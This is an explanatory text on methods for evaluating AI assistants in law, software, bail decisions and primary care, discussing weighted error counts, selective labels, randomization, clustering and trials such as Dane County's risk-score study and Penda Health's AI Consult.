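An evaluator can avoid hiding serious errors in an average by counting each type of error separately and giving it a weight. Suppose 1,000 memos written without AI contain 300 minor errors and 16 invented cases, while 1,000 written with it contain 200 minor errors and 43 invented cases. The invented-case figures are close to the trial's hallucination rates for no AI and o1-preview, and the minor-error figures are made up. If a minor error counts as 1 and an invented case counts as *w*, the assistant changes the weighted total by −100 + 27*w*.

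The assistant does better only if *w* is below about 3.7. The total falls by 46 at a weight of 2 and rises by 170 at a weight of 10. For a rough draft that a colleague will check, 3.7 may be about right. For a court filing it is far too low, because courts penalize some errors much more heavily than a misplaced comma. Clio reports that courts imposed $145,000 in sanctions for AI misuse in the first quarter of 2026, including $109,700 against one Oregon attorney.

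The weights are a matter of opinion, but an unweighted average also involves a choice of weights. It gives clarity the same weight as accuracy, which few clients would accept.

### Harm that appears later

A programmer can finish a feature quickly but leave code that the next programmer struggles to change. Tests run when the feature is finished won't reveal this. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem by having other people continue the work.

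In the first phase, programmers added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, 75 different programmers each received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI. Nearly all of the 151 participants in the two phases were professionals. Those extending AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, versus 173 for code written without AI. The 37-minute difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for AI-assisted code. Automated scores of code quality did not differ significantly either.

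This is mildly reassuring, but the trial could have missed a real problem. The researchers had wanted 128 people in the second phase, and with 75 they had only about a 17% chance of detecting a small effect. They also did not assign AI at random in the first phase, but mostly gave it to people who already liked working with it. This group had somewhat more Java beginners, which the researchers adjusted for in part of their analysis. Only programs that passed an acceptance test went on to the second phase, so the trial could not measure the trouble that broken code causes.

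The experiment also took place in late 2024, before coding agents that write whole programs became common. Borg and colleagues describe a more recent study of 806 software projects, in which He and colleagues found that adopting the AI code editor Cursor sped up development but was followed by more complex code and more warnings from automated checks. Those warnings may predict future trouble, but they measure it less directly than the time another programmer needs to make a change.

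### Security flaws in assisted code

A security flaw can go unnoticed for years, so researchers usually look for flaws in the code instead of waiting for an attack. An early experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), found that people with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. More recent trials have not found a significant decline in security.

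Mousavi and colleagues gave 44 professional developers two tasks involving security, one to do with GitHub Copilot and one without AI. The easier task was to set up an encrypted connection, and the harder one was to let an application read a user's Gmail inbox with permission. On the harder task, 10 of 22 developers produced working code without AI, and 20 of 22 did with Copilot. None of the programs that the researchers checked was fully secure, with or without Copilot.

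Checking whether code was fully secure was too strict a test to reveal harm here, because no unaided developer passed it, so Copilot users could not do worse. Counting individual flaws is more informative. On the easier task, 19 of 22 unaided developers and 18 of 22 Copilot users allowed outdated encryption, and two unaided developers and one Copilot user wrote code that would trust any server. These differences are too small to show an effect in either direction.

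The choice of denominator also matters. All the working programs for the Gmail task were insecure, so the rate of insecurity among working programs was 100% in both groups. But the number of these programs doubled from 10 to 20, and a program that doesn't run is unlikely to expose anyone's email. Whether the extra 10 count as harm depends on what the unaided developers would have done next. In a real job, many would have kept trying until their program worked, and it might have been just as insecure.

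Egli and Balebako recommend testing security only in code that works, so that broken programs do not distort the results. But when an assistant helps more people produce working code, the two groups left under this rule contain different kinds of people. The unaided developers who succeed are probably more skilled than average, while the assisted group includes weaker developers who would have failed alone. An evaluator should therefore also report results for everyone originally assigned to each group.

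In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers to build part of a website with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. They checked the 138 working programs for five flaws. On average, programs avoided 1.81 of the five flaws without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences were not statistically significant, though the gap between paid Gemini and no AI came close.

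| Share of working programs with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40.4% | 17.1% | 20% |
| Database commands can be injected (SQL injection) | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Malicious scripts can run in the page (cross-site scripting) | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Forged requests accepted (cross-site request forgery) | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Input not properly checked | 83% | 90% | 78% |

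The average gives all five flaws equal weight. Free Gemini scored better than no AI overall, although two of the flaws were slightly more common with it. Those increases could easily be due to chance, but a company especially worried about malicious scripts would want to investigate further before relying on the average.

Evidence on newer coding agents is more worrying but harder to interpret. *SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of real programming sessions, found that code changes written almost entirely by agents introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of changes written by people alone. Nobody assigned the work at random, so developers may have given agents different kinds of tasks or checked code less carefully on projects where security mattered little. The trials with random assignment used older assistants on tasks lasting a few hours, so their results don't rule out that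 agents make code less secure.

Developers' opinions cannot replace these measurements. On the harder task in Mousavi and colleagues' trial, only five people working unaided and two using Copilot recognized that their code was insecure.

### A procedure for evaluators

Before the trial starts, the evaluator should describe the worst error that the assistant could plausibly cause or prevent. The description has to be specific enough for two people to apply it the same way. For a tool that helps lawyers write court filings, the description might be "the filing cites a case that does not exist."

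The evaluator then counts that error the same way in assisted and unaided work. In this example, people who don't know which filings involved AI would look up every citation in every filing.

Serious errors are often rare, so a trial must be large to detect a change in them. If invented cases appear in 1.6% of unaided filings and 4.3% of assisted ones, a trial needs roughly 600 filings in each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The trial of Vincent and o1-preview had 127 students and at most 254 pieces of work in each condition. An evaluator who cannot collect enough cases should report the confidence interval for the worst error and should not present a non-significant result as evidence of safety.

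The evaluator also has to fix the weight before anyone sees the results, because afterwards it is easy to choose one that favors the preferred conclusion. The evaluator could ask lawyers, clients and court staff how many minor errors they would accept to avoid one invented case, and should publish their answer in a dated registration, together with the definition of the error and the counting method. The researchers in the Vincent and o1-preview trial registered it more than six weeks after it ended and did not list hallucinations among the outcomes, so the registration is not evidence that they had planned to count them.

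The evaluator reports how many times the worst error occurred in each group, alongside the weighted total, and states the weight at which the verdict would change. A law firm that considers invented cases more serious than the evaluator did can then reach its own verdict.

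## Comparing decisions when the decision hides the outcome

A judge at a bail hearing in the United States decides whether an arrested person can go home on a promise to return to court or must first deposit money. If the judge releases the person on a promise, the court can later see whether that was a mistake, because the person either commits a new crime before trial or doesn't. If the judge demands cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done if released without bail. People who cannot pay stay in jail, and those who pay and go free may behave differently because they have money at stake.

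In the *selective labels* problem, a decision determines which outcomes anyone can later observe. A lender who rejects an application never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, and a doctor who leaves a patient untreated never learns whether the treatment would have worked. An evaluator checking whether an assistant made such decisions worse can therefore see only some of the mistakes.

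Visible outcomes alone can mislead. Suppose judges without advice hear 1,000 cases and release 700 people, of whom 140 reoffend. Judges who see an assistant's recommendation hear another 1,000 cases and release 740 people, of whom 144 reoffend. The reoffending rate among released people is lower with the assistant, at 19.5% rather than 20%, but four more people reoffend. Neither the rate nor the count shows how many people had to post bail needlessly.

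Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) prove in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that an evaluator can still calculate the net effect of the advice if cases are randomly assigned to include it, even though the error rates with and without advice both remain unknown.

### Finding the difference between two unknown error rates

The proof starts from a potential outcome, which is whether a person would reoffend after a simple release. The judge's decision doesn't change this outcome but may hide it. The decision and the potential outcome together place each case in one of four groups, which the table shows for the invented example.

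| Group | Without advice | With advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, does not reoffend (true negative) | 560 | 596 | +36 |
| Released, reoffends (false negative, or missed reoffender) | 140 | 144 | +4 |
| Cash bail, would not have reoffended (false positive, or needless bail) | 36 to 296 | 0 to 260 | −36 |
| Cash bail, would have reoffended (true positive) | 4 to 264 | 0 to 260 | −4 |

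The evaluator can count the first two groups directly. Their shares of all cases are *TN* and *FN*, and the share of needless bails is *FP*. A subscript 1 means with advice and 0 means without it.

Everyone who would not reoffend after release is either a true negative or a false positive, so *TN* + *FP* is the share of such people among all the cases. Random assignment makes that share the same in both groups, apart from chance:

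*TN*₁ + *FP*₁ = *TN*₀ + *FP*₀

Rearranging gives the change in needless bail:

*FP*₁ − *FP*₀ = −(*TN*₁ − *TN*₀)

In other words, each additional correct release means one needless bail fewer. The right-hand side involves only people whom the judges released, so the evaluator can calculate it without knowing *FP*₁ or *FP*₀. If a missed reoffender counts as 1 and a needless bail counts as *w*, the net effect on weighted errors is:

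(*FN*₁ − *FN*₀) − *w*(*TN*₁ − *TN*₀)

In the example this is 4 − 36*w* per 1,000 cases. With equal weights, the advice prevents 32 errors. It does harm only if *w* is below one ninth, which is the view of someone who would accept more than nine needless bails to avoid one missed reoffender.

With equal weights, the error rate could be anywhere from 17.6% to 43.6% for judges without advice and from 14.4% to 40.4% for judges with advice. Whatever the true rates are, the rate with advice is 3.2 points lower. A real trial would add sampling error, and a difference of four missed reoffenders between two groups of 1,000 could easily be due to chance.

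The same calculation works for loans. An evaluator would count the good and bad loans that lenders made with and without advice. If lenders with advice made 36 more good loans per 1,000 applications, they also rejected 36 fewer applicants who would have repaid.

### What the calculation assumes

The first condition is that the advice is provided at random. Ben-Michael and colleagues also allow data from ordinary use, but the evaluator must then have recorded every source of confounding, which is much harder to guarantee.

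The advice must also affect the outcome only through the decision. A judge who told an arrested person about a high risk score might frighten that person into behaving better, and the calculation would then count the improvement as the result of a better choice of whom to release. The score could also lead the judge to order closer monitoring of someone who goes free. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, raise this second possibility about their own trial, in which they analyzed bail but not the other conditions of release.

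Finally, advice in one case must not affect decisions in others, as it would if judges learned from the scores they saw and applied what they learned to cases without scores.

The evaluator does not need to know why judges decided as they did, which is a considerable advantage because judges learn things that never enter a dataset. In the experiment that Imai and colleagues analyzed, the judge read a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the defense lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job and family.

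The definition of a correct decision has a weakness. It counts cash bail as correct for people who would reoffend whether they were simply released or had to post bail, even though bail prevents nothing in their case. The same problem arises in medicine when a patient would get worse with or without a drug. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limit and explain that a definition based on both potential outcomes would generally need stronger assumptions.

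### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The PSA is much simpler than a modern AI assistant. It adds up points for a person's criminal history, current charge and age (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*). This produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a new crime and one for the risk of missing a court date, and a warning flag for violent crime. Separate county rules turn these into a recommendation for cash bail or for a signature bond, which is a release without payment.

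A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. If the number was even, staff gave the judge a printout with the scores and the recommendation. Dane County CJC's *2024 Year in Review* notes that these judges, whom the county calls commissioners, did not have to follow the recommendation.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it, an increase of 5.6 points (95% interval 1.6 to 9.7). The judge released people at nearly the same rate in both groups, in 705 of 943 cases without the printout and 705 of 948 with it. The PSA therefore seems to have changed which people the judge released more than how many.

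The table gives the effects on errors, using figures from Shin's *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The ranges in the first column of results are 95% confidence intervals. Those in the other two columns run from the lowest to the highest effect possible given the hidden outcomes, and don't account for sampling error.

| Change in percentage points | Judge with PSA minus judge alone | PSA alone minus judge alone | PSA alone minus judge with PSA |
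|---|---|---|---|
| Missed reoffenders | +1.8 (−1.8 to 5.4) | −4.0 to +2.0 | −5.8 to +0.2 |
| Needless cash bail | +2.4 (−1.9 to 6.7) | +6.7 to +12.7 | +4.2 to +10.2 |
| All errors, equally weighted | +4.2 (−2.8 to 11.2) | +2.7 to +14.7 | −1.6 to +10.4 |

Showing the judge the PSA did not significantly change either kind of error. Both estimated error rates were higher with the PSA. They rose together because the judge released almost the same share of people in each group, so each additional release of someone who reoffended replaced a correct release.

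These results are weak evidence that the PSA made no difference. The interval for all errors includes an increase of 11 points, which would be a serious harm. In *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that a trial of 2,000 cases would have only a 30% chance of detecting a true change of five points. Shin warns that the data cover only part of the trial and half of the planned follow-up, and that the researchers use them to illustrate the method, not to draw conclusions about the PSA.

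The researchers also looked for cases in which showing the printout might help. Their best rule would show it only when both risk scores were fairly high and the violence flag was raised. This rule would reduce errors by about one percentage point compared with never showing the printout, a small gain given that the rule was chosen using the same data.

### If the tool decided alone

No one in Dane County let the PSA decide by itself, but staff calculated its recommendation in every case. When it recommended cash bail and the judge released the person, the outcome shows whether bail would have been unnecessary. The difficult cases are those where the PSA recommended release and the judge set bail, which happened in 89 of the 943 cases without the printout.

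An evaluator can calculate the worst possible result for the PSA by assuming that all 89 people would have reoffended, and the best by assuming that none would have. The true result lies between these limits. Random assignment narrows the range because any assumption about the hidden outcomes has to fit both groups, and judges who saw the printout released more of the people for whom the PSA recommended release, which reveals more outcomes. For missed reoffenders, the remaining range is six points wide.

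The limits are narrow enough to show that the PSA alone would have led to needless cash bail more often than the judge did. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge set it in about 25%. Part of this gap may come from the county's rules for turning scores into recommendations. A more lenient cutoff would lead to needless bail less often with the same scores, but it would also miss more reoffenders.

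Whether the PSA is worse overall depends on how much a needless bail counts relative to a missed reoffender. Ben-Michael and colleagues find that the judge alone does better if a needless bail counts at least 1.78 times as much. At lower weights, sampling error leaves it unclear which is better. The researchers tried weights from one hundredth to one hundred and found none at which the data favored the PSA. In a longer preprint with the same title, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) repeat the test for other outcomes. The judge did better at weights of 1.63 and above when the aim was to prevent missed court dates, and at 0.35 and above when it was to prevent violent crime.

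Preferring the judge to the PSA does not mean that the judge's decisions were good. The researchers also compared the judge with a rule of never demanding cash bail, and that rule did better once a needless bail was counted as roughly twice as bad as a missed reoffender. Someone who cares enough about needless bail to prefer the judge to the PSA is therefore close to preferring no cash bail at all.

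Without random assignment, the limits can be too wide to show which decisions were better. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,022 offenders in Pennsylvania, whose judges had all decided without a risk tool. They compared the judges' decisions with predictions by a tool, by online workers, and by online workers who had seen the tool's prediction. Zero fell within the limits in every comparison, so any of the alternatives could have been better or worse than the judges.

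#### A language model as the judge

The same records can test any system that can make a recommendation for each case. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open language model, the PSA's inputs and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It recommended needless bail significantly more often than the judge did, overall and in every group by race and sex, and the difference in missed reoffenders was generally not significant.

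This result comes from one model and one prompt, and much stronger models have since appeared. The prompt called for bail if the risks were "too high" but didn't specify how to weigh a needless bail against a new crime, so different wording might have made the model more lenient. The model also lacked the police account and the lawyers' statements. Researchers could run a current model on the same cases without a new experiment, but a fair test of what it could do in court would require giving it everything the judge heard.

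### The final report

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the results of the whole trial for the county.

| | Interim data | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | First 12 months, first arrests only | All 30 months |
| Follow-up | One year | Two years |
| Judge's decisions | Agreement with the PSA up 5.6 points | Modest shift toward the PSA's recommendations |
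| Main result on crime | Errors up 4.2 points, not significant | New crimes in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without, not significant |

The shift in decisions was clearest among people at high risk. Of those who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the judge had the PSA, compared with 58% when the judge did not. Yet the final report found no significant change in new crimes, violent crimes, missed court dates, days in jail before trial or racial fairness.

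On crime, the final report compares how often everyone in each group reoffended, whatever the judge decided, while the interim analysis examines whether the judge chose the right people to release. If bail has little effect on behavior, the overall crime rate will stay about the same even if the judge's choices become much better or much worse.

Danser and colleagues suspect this is part of the explanation. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave after a signature bond but not after cash bail. If that figure also holds for new crimes, even a perfect tool could lower the reoffending rate by no more than about five percentage points. It would also mean that cash bail prevents roughly one in six of the new crimes that would follow simple release. Most of the missed reoffenders in the interim analysis would then have reoffended even with cash bail, which is a reason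 to give needless bail more weight.

Advice may also help more where judges are stricter. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite an older randomized trial in which a simple risk tool, combined with telephone reminders, raised the share of defendants released without bail from 14% to 60% without significantly changing the rate of missed court dates. The reminders may account for some of that success, but Dane County also had less room for an increase, because the judge was already releasing about 75% of people without the PSA.

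The other suspected explanation is that the PSA predicts poorly. In Dane County, people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. Advancing Pretrial's *PSA Research* lists studies from other places with similarly modest results. In Fulton County, Georgia, a person who was arrested again had a 65% chance of having a higher score for new crime than a person who was not; guessing would give 50%. In Pierce County, Washington, the figure was 61%.

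Selective labels affect this evidence too, because researchers can check a prediction only for people who left jail. The Fulton County study excluded 13,965 people who stayed in jail until their cases ended. Judges who release someone with a high PSA score may have other reasons to trust that person, such as a steady job. The high scorers who are released may therefore be safer than those who stay in jail, which would make the PSA look less accurate than it is.

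## Randomizing who gets the assistant

In Dane County, the case number determined whether the judge saw the risk score, so the same judge decided some cases with it and some without. An evaluator can also assign an assistant at random to tasks, people or whole sites. The *unit of randomization* is whatever is randomly assigned to have the assistant or go without it. Smaller units make a trial more precise but protect less against *contamination*, which occurs when the assistant influences people or cases that are meant to be without it.

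| Unit | Example | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | A patient or a bail hearing | Many units, and the same person decides with and without the assistant | People apply what the assistant taught them to their unaided cases |
| Task | A contract or a software feature | Differences in skill between people largely cancel out | Lessons carry over from one task to the next |
| Person | A clinician or a lawyer | Nobody has to switch back and forth | Colleagues pass on advice, and there are fewer units |
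| Site | A clinic or a law firm | Colleagues all work under the same conditions | There are few units, and they may differ a lot |

Randomizing cases works well for a tool that teaches its users little, such as one that gives a score from 1 to 6, but less well for a language model that explains its advice. A doctor who learns from the assistant on Monday that a certain cough does not need antibiotics will still know it on Tuesday, when the assistant is switched off. Randomizing tasks, as researchers have done with law students and programmers, has the same weakness.

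Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has taken part in two large trials that randomized people. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Its assistant, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during the visit. A green mark means it found no problem, a yellow mark offers optional advice, and a red mark is a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

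### Clustering

A clinician's skills and habits affect all of her patients, so their outcomes tend to be related, which statisticians call *clustering*. If she tends to miss pneumonia, for example, several of her patients may do badly for the same reason. Data from 90 of her patients therefore provide less information about an assistant than data from 90 patients who each see a different clinician.

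They measure it with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ, which is the correlation between the outcomes of two patients of the same clinician. If each outcome has variance σ² and a clinician sees *m* patients, the variance of their average outcome is:

(σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The first part is the variance for *m* unrelated patients. The part in square brackets, called the *design effect*, is how many times larger the sample must be because of clustering. With 90 patients per clinician, even a correlation of 0.01 gives a design effect of 1 + 89 × 0.01 = 1.89, so the trial needs nearly twice as many patients as it would without clustering.

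Each additional patient of the same clinician adds less information, so recruiting more clinicians is usually better. At that correlation, 90 patients of one clinician provide about as much information as 48 unrelated patients, and 900 provide only about as much as 90.

Clustering is also the main drawback of randomizing sites. A trial with 9,347 patients in Penda's 16 clinics would average about 584 patients per clinic, which gives a design effect of 6.8 if the correlation within clinics is also 0.01. With only eight clinics in each group, one unusually good or bad clinic could also distort the result.

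### The study by Penda and OpenAI

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 of Penda's clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half the clinicians in each clinic. After some clinicians departed, 57 remained with the tool and 49 without it. The control group had a *silent deployment*, in which the assistant ran and Penda recorded its alerts, but the clinicians did not see them.

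Independent physicians then read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main part of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). Adjusting for clustering and for differences between clinics and patients barely changed these figures.

The results are encouraging, but they reflect coaching as well as the software. Penda coached the clinicians who had the tool and showed them how they ranked against their peers in resolving red alerts. In the first month, before the coaching began and while Penda was still fixing slow responses, treatment errors were only 4% lower, and the interval included zero. A clinic that installed the same software without the coaching might see a smaller benefit.

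The published figures imply that the physicians who graded the notes found diagnostic errors in about 35% of control visits and treatment errors in about 57%. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* suggests that these unusually high rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reported reductions in errors. Pairs of physicians who graded the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa of 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment). OpenAI, which sells the underlying model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

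Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda had answers from fewer than 40% of patients.

#### Better notes or better care

Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested for this problem in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. Each case served as its own control, which removes differences between patients and between health workers. An on-site physician examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the two plans without knowing which came first.

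The feedback led health workers to change their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who only read the notes preferred the revised plans. The on-site physicians, who had seen the patients, found little or no improvement. Laboratory tests showed that the feedback led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anemia.

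Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. The study shows that people who read notes can see an improvement where a physician who examined the patient sees almost none. Korom and colleagues' main results come entirely from such readers. The study does not refute the Kenyan result, because it tested a different tool, used by people with less training than Penda's clinicians.

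### The independent trial

A second trial of AI Consult measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They published the results in Nature Medicine in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Most of the researchers came from outside Penda and OpenAI, but two authors hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI supplied free computing and technical advice.

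The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, missed diagnoses and death. Interviewers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool decided which events counted as failures.

| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 52 | 51 |
| Patients in the main analysis | 4,693 | 4,654 |
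| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospitalized or died | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

Treatment failure was slightly more common with AI Consult, and the odds ratio calculated directly from the table is 1.08, or 8% higher odds. However, the main analysis, which adjusted for clinic and clinician, gave an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), or 23% lower odds with the tool.

#### How the two results can disagree

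Adjustment can reverse a result when the groups are unevenly spread across clinics that differ in how often treatment fails. Consider two invented clinics:

| | Failures with the assistant | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 44 of 1,100 (4.0%) | 20 of 400 (5.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 of 100 (1.0%) | 12 of 600 (2.0%) |
| Both clinics | 45 of 1,200 (3.75%) | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) |

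The assistant lowers the failure rate by one percentage point in each clinic. But the combined rate is higher with the assistant, because most patients in the assistant group attended the clinic with sicker patients. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

The real trial was similarly uneven. The clinic in Zimmerman, a Nairobi neighborhood, had 1,088 patients with AI Consult and 401 without it, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 with it and 585 without. Korom and colleagues had partly avoided this problem by splitting the clinicians at each clinic between the two groups. Agweyu and colleagues describe assigning clinicians in small blocks, which keeps the groups equal in size overall but does not balance them within each clinic.

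The uneven split is a plausible explanation, but readers cannot check it because the article does not give the number of failures in each clinic. Differences between clinicians may also matter. If a few clinicians with the tool had many failures, they would raise the raw rate, but the adjusted analysis would attribute part of the excess to them rather than to the tool.

The estimates for individual clinics favored AI Consult in 14 of the 16, but this is weaker support than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average.

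#### What the interval rules out

Agweyu and colleagues convert the adjusted result into five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to 1 more. If the adjustment is right, AI Consult did not cause a large increase in treatment failures. It also did not halve the failure rate from 2% to 1%, the effect the trial was designed to detect, although the interval excludes this only narrowly. When the researchers also adjusted for age, diagnosis and other characteristics, the lower limit of the odds ratio fell to 0.50.

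The unadjusted result is less reassuring. The raw rates differ by 1.5 failures per 1,000 patients, with a simple 95% interval from about 4 fewer to 7 more, and accounting for clustering would widen that interval. The trial also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI Consult group and 29 in the control group. These numbers are small for a trial of this size, but each group had only about 100 failures, so a handful more among the missing patients would matter.

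The evidence on hospitalization or death is much weaker. The adjusted odds ratio was also 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the odds to nearly double the odds.

Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes. Among 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with AI Consult (1.25 to 2.34). Outcomes did not clearly improve, perhaps partly because many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

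#### The audit of red alerts

Experts also reviewed the advice that came with 1,000 red alerts:

| Experts' rating | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 716 cases. Even if every piece of neutral or unsafe advice led to an unjustified choice, 634 of the 716 would still have involved safe advice. Clinicians therefore seem to have neglected good advice much more often than they followed bad advice.

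Like other counts of harmful advice, the audit has no baseline, so it cannot show how many decisions the assistant made worse. It also covered only red alerts, which left out cases in which AI Consult wrongly showed green and a clinician stopped checking as a result.

### Whether the control clinicians had used the tool before

The trial's control group was meant to show how clinicians perform without AI Consult. PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the trial, summarized the plan in *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), which states that clinicians in this group "will not use the LLM." That was mostly true, but a software error briefly gave some of them access and affected 45 visits.

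Many of the clinicians had probably used the assistant earlier. In February 2024, Penda introduced a first version, which clinicians consulted by pressing a button. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that its use across the 16 clinics rose from 4% of visits to 47% within eight months. By September 2024, clinicians in seven of the clinics were using it in more than 60% of consultations, according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*.

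Penda then gave the new version to half its clinicians for its study with OpenAI, which ended on April 18, 2025. The independent trial began enrolling patients four days later. Agweyu and colleagues do not report how many control clinicians had used either version. If they assigned clinicians without regard to the earlier study, about half of the control clinicians who had taken part in that study would have just used the new version for up to 11 weeks.

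Earlier use of AI Consult could bias the baseline in either direction. Some clinicians told Obong'o and colleagues that they learned from the tool, and in Penda's study, clinicians who had the tool triggered fewer initial red alerts over time. If control clinicians remembered what they had learned, they would make fewer errors than clinicians who had never used AI Consult, and the trial would understate the tool's benefit. If they had come to depend on it, they would make more errors without it, and the trial would overstate the benefit.

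The trial therefore estimates the effect of having the tool among clinicians who mostly knew it already. That estimate helps Penda decide whether to keep the tool, but it is a less reliable guide for a clinic that has never had an AI assistant. Future trials could record each clinician's past use and report results separately for those with little or none.

Control clinicians could also have learned from colleagues during either trial. In Korom and colleagues' survey, one clinician wrote that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI." Agweyu and colleagues argue that separate consulting rooms and individual logins limited this contamination, but accept that they could not fully prevent it.

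### Comparing groups as assigned

People who are given an assistant do not always use it. An *intention-to-treat* analysis compares everyone assigned to have the assistant with everyone assigned not to, whether or not they used it. Comparing those who used it with those who didn't would bring back confounding, because people choose when to use an assistant.

TRICORDER, a British trial of a stethoscope with built-in AI, shows how much the choice can matter. The device analyzes heart sounds and electrical signals for signs of heart failure and two other conditions. The researchers randomized whole general practices. *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* (Hinze) reports that 96 practices with 701,933 registered patients received the stethoscopes and training, while 109 practices with 851,242 patients carried on as usual.

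After a year, practices with the stethoscope had not found more heart failure than those without it. The trial report, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection*, puts their detection rate at 0.94 times that of the other practices, with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 1.02, or from a 14% drop to a 2% gain. Yet detection was significantly higher where doctors had actually used the device.

Doctors would tend to use the stethoscope when a patient was breathless or had swollen ankles, and such patients are more likely to have heart failure however they are examined. The researchers could adjust for recorded differences between patients, but not for a doctor's unrecorded suspicion. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, concludes from the comparison of the assigned groups that there is no good evidence of a benefit.

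Doctors recorded 12,725 examinations with the device, fewer than two for every 100 registered patients, so most patients in those practices were never examined with it. Comparing the assigned groups shows a health service what happens when it hands out the stethoscopes and trains people to use them. It does not show whether the device works when a doctor examines a patient with it.

#### Randomized encouragement

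An evaluator can randomly choose some people to receive *encouragement* to use the assistant, such as training or reminders, and leave the others alone. This lets the evaluator estimate the effect of use without comparing users with non-users, even when everyone already has access to the assistant and nobody can take it away.

Suppose a law firm encourages half its lawyers to use an assistant. The encouraged lawyers use it for 60% of their documents and make serious errors in 3.4% of them. The others use it for 20% of their documents and make serious errors in 3.0%. Encouragement raised use by 40 percentage points and errors by 0.4 points. If the extra use caused all the extra errors, the assistant's effect on the documents concerned was:

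(3.4 − 3.0) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 1.0 percentage point

This calculation is valid only if encouragement affects errors solely through use of the assistant and doesn't lead anyone to use the assistant less. Penda's coaching might have failed the first condition even if Penda had assigned it at random, because clinicians could have learned some medicine from discussing real cases with their coaches, without reading an alert.

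The estimate also applies only to documents for which encouragement changed whether the lawyer used the assistant. It excludes lawyers who would have used the assistant anyway and those who would have refused regardless. If encouragement hardly changes use, the evaluator divides by a number close to zero, and the estimate becomes too uncertain to be helpful.

### How many patients it takes to detect a rare harm

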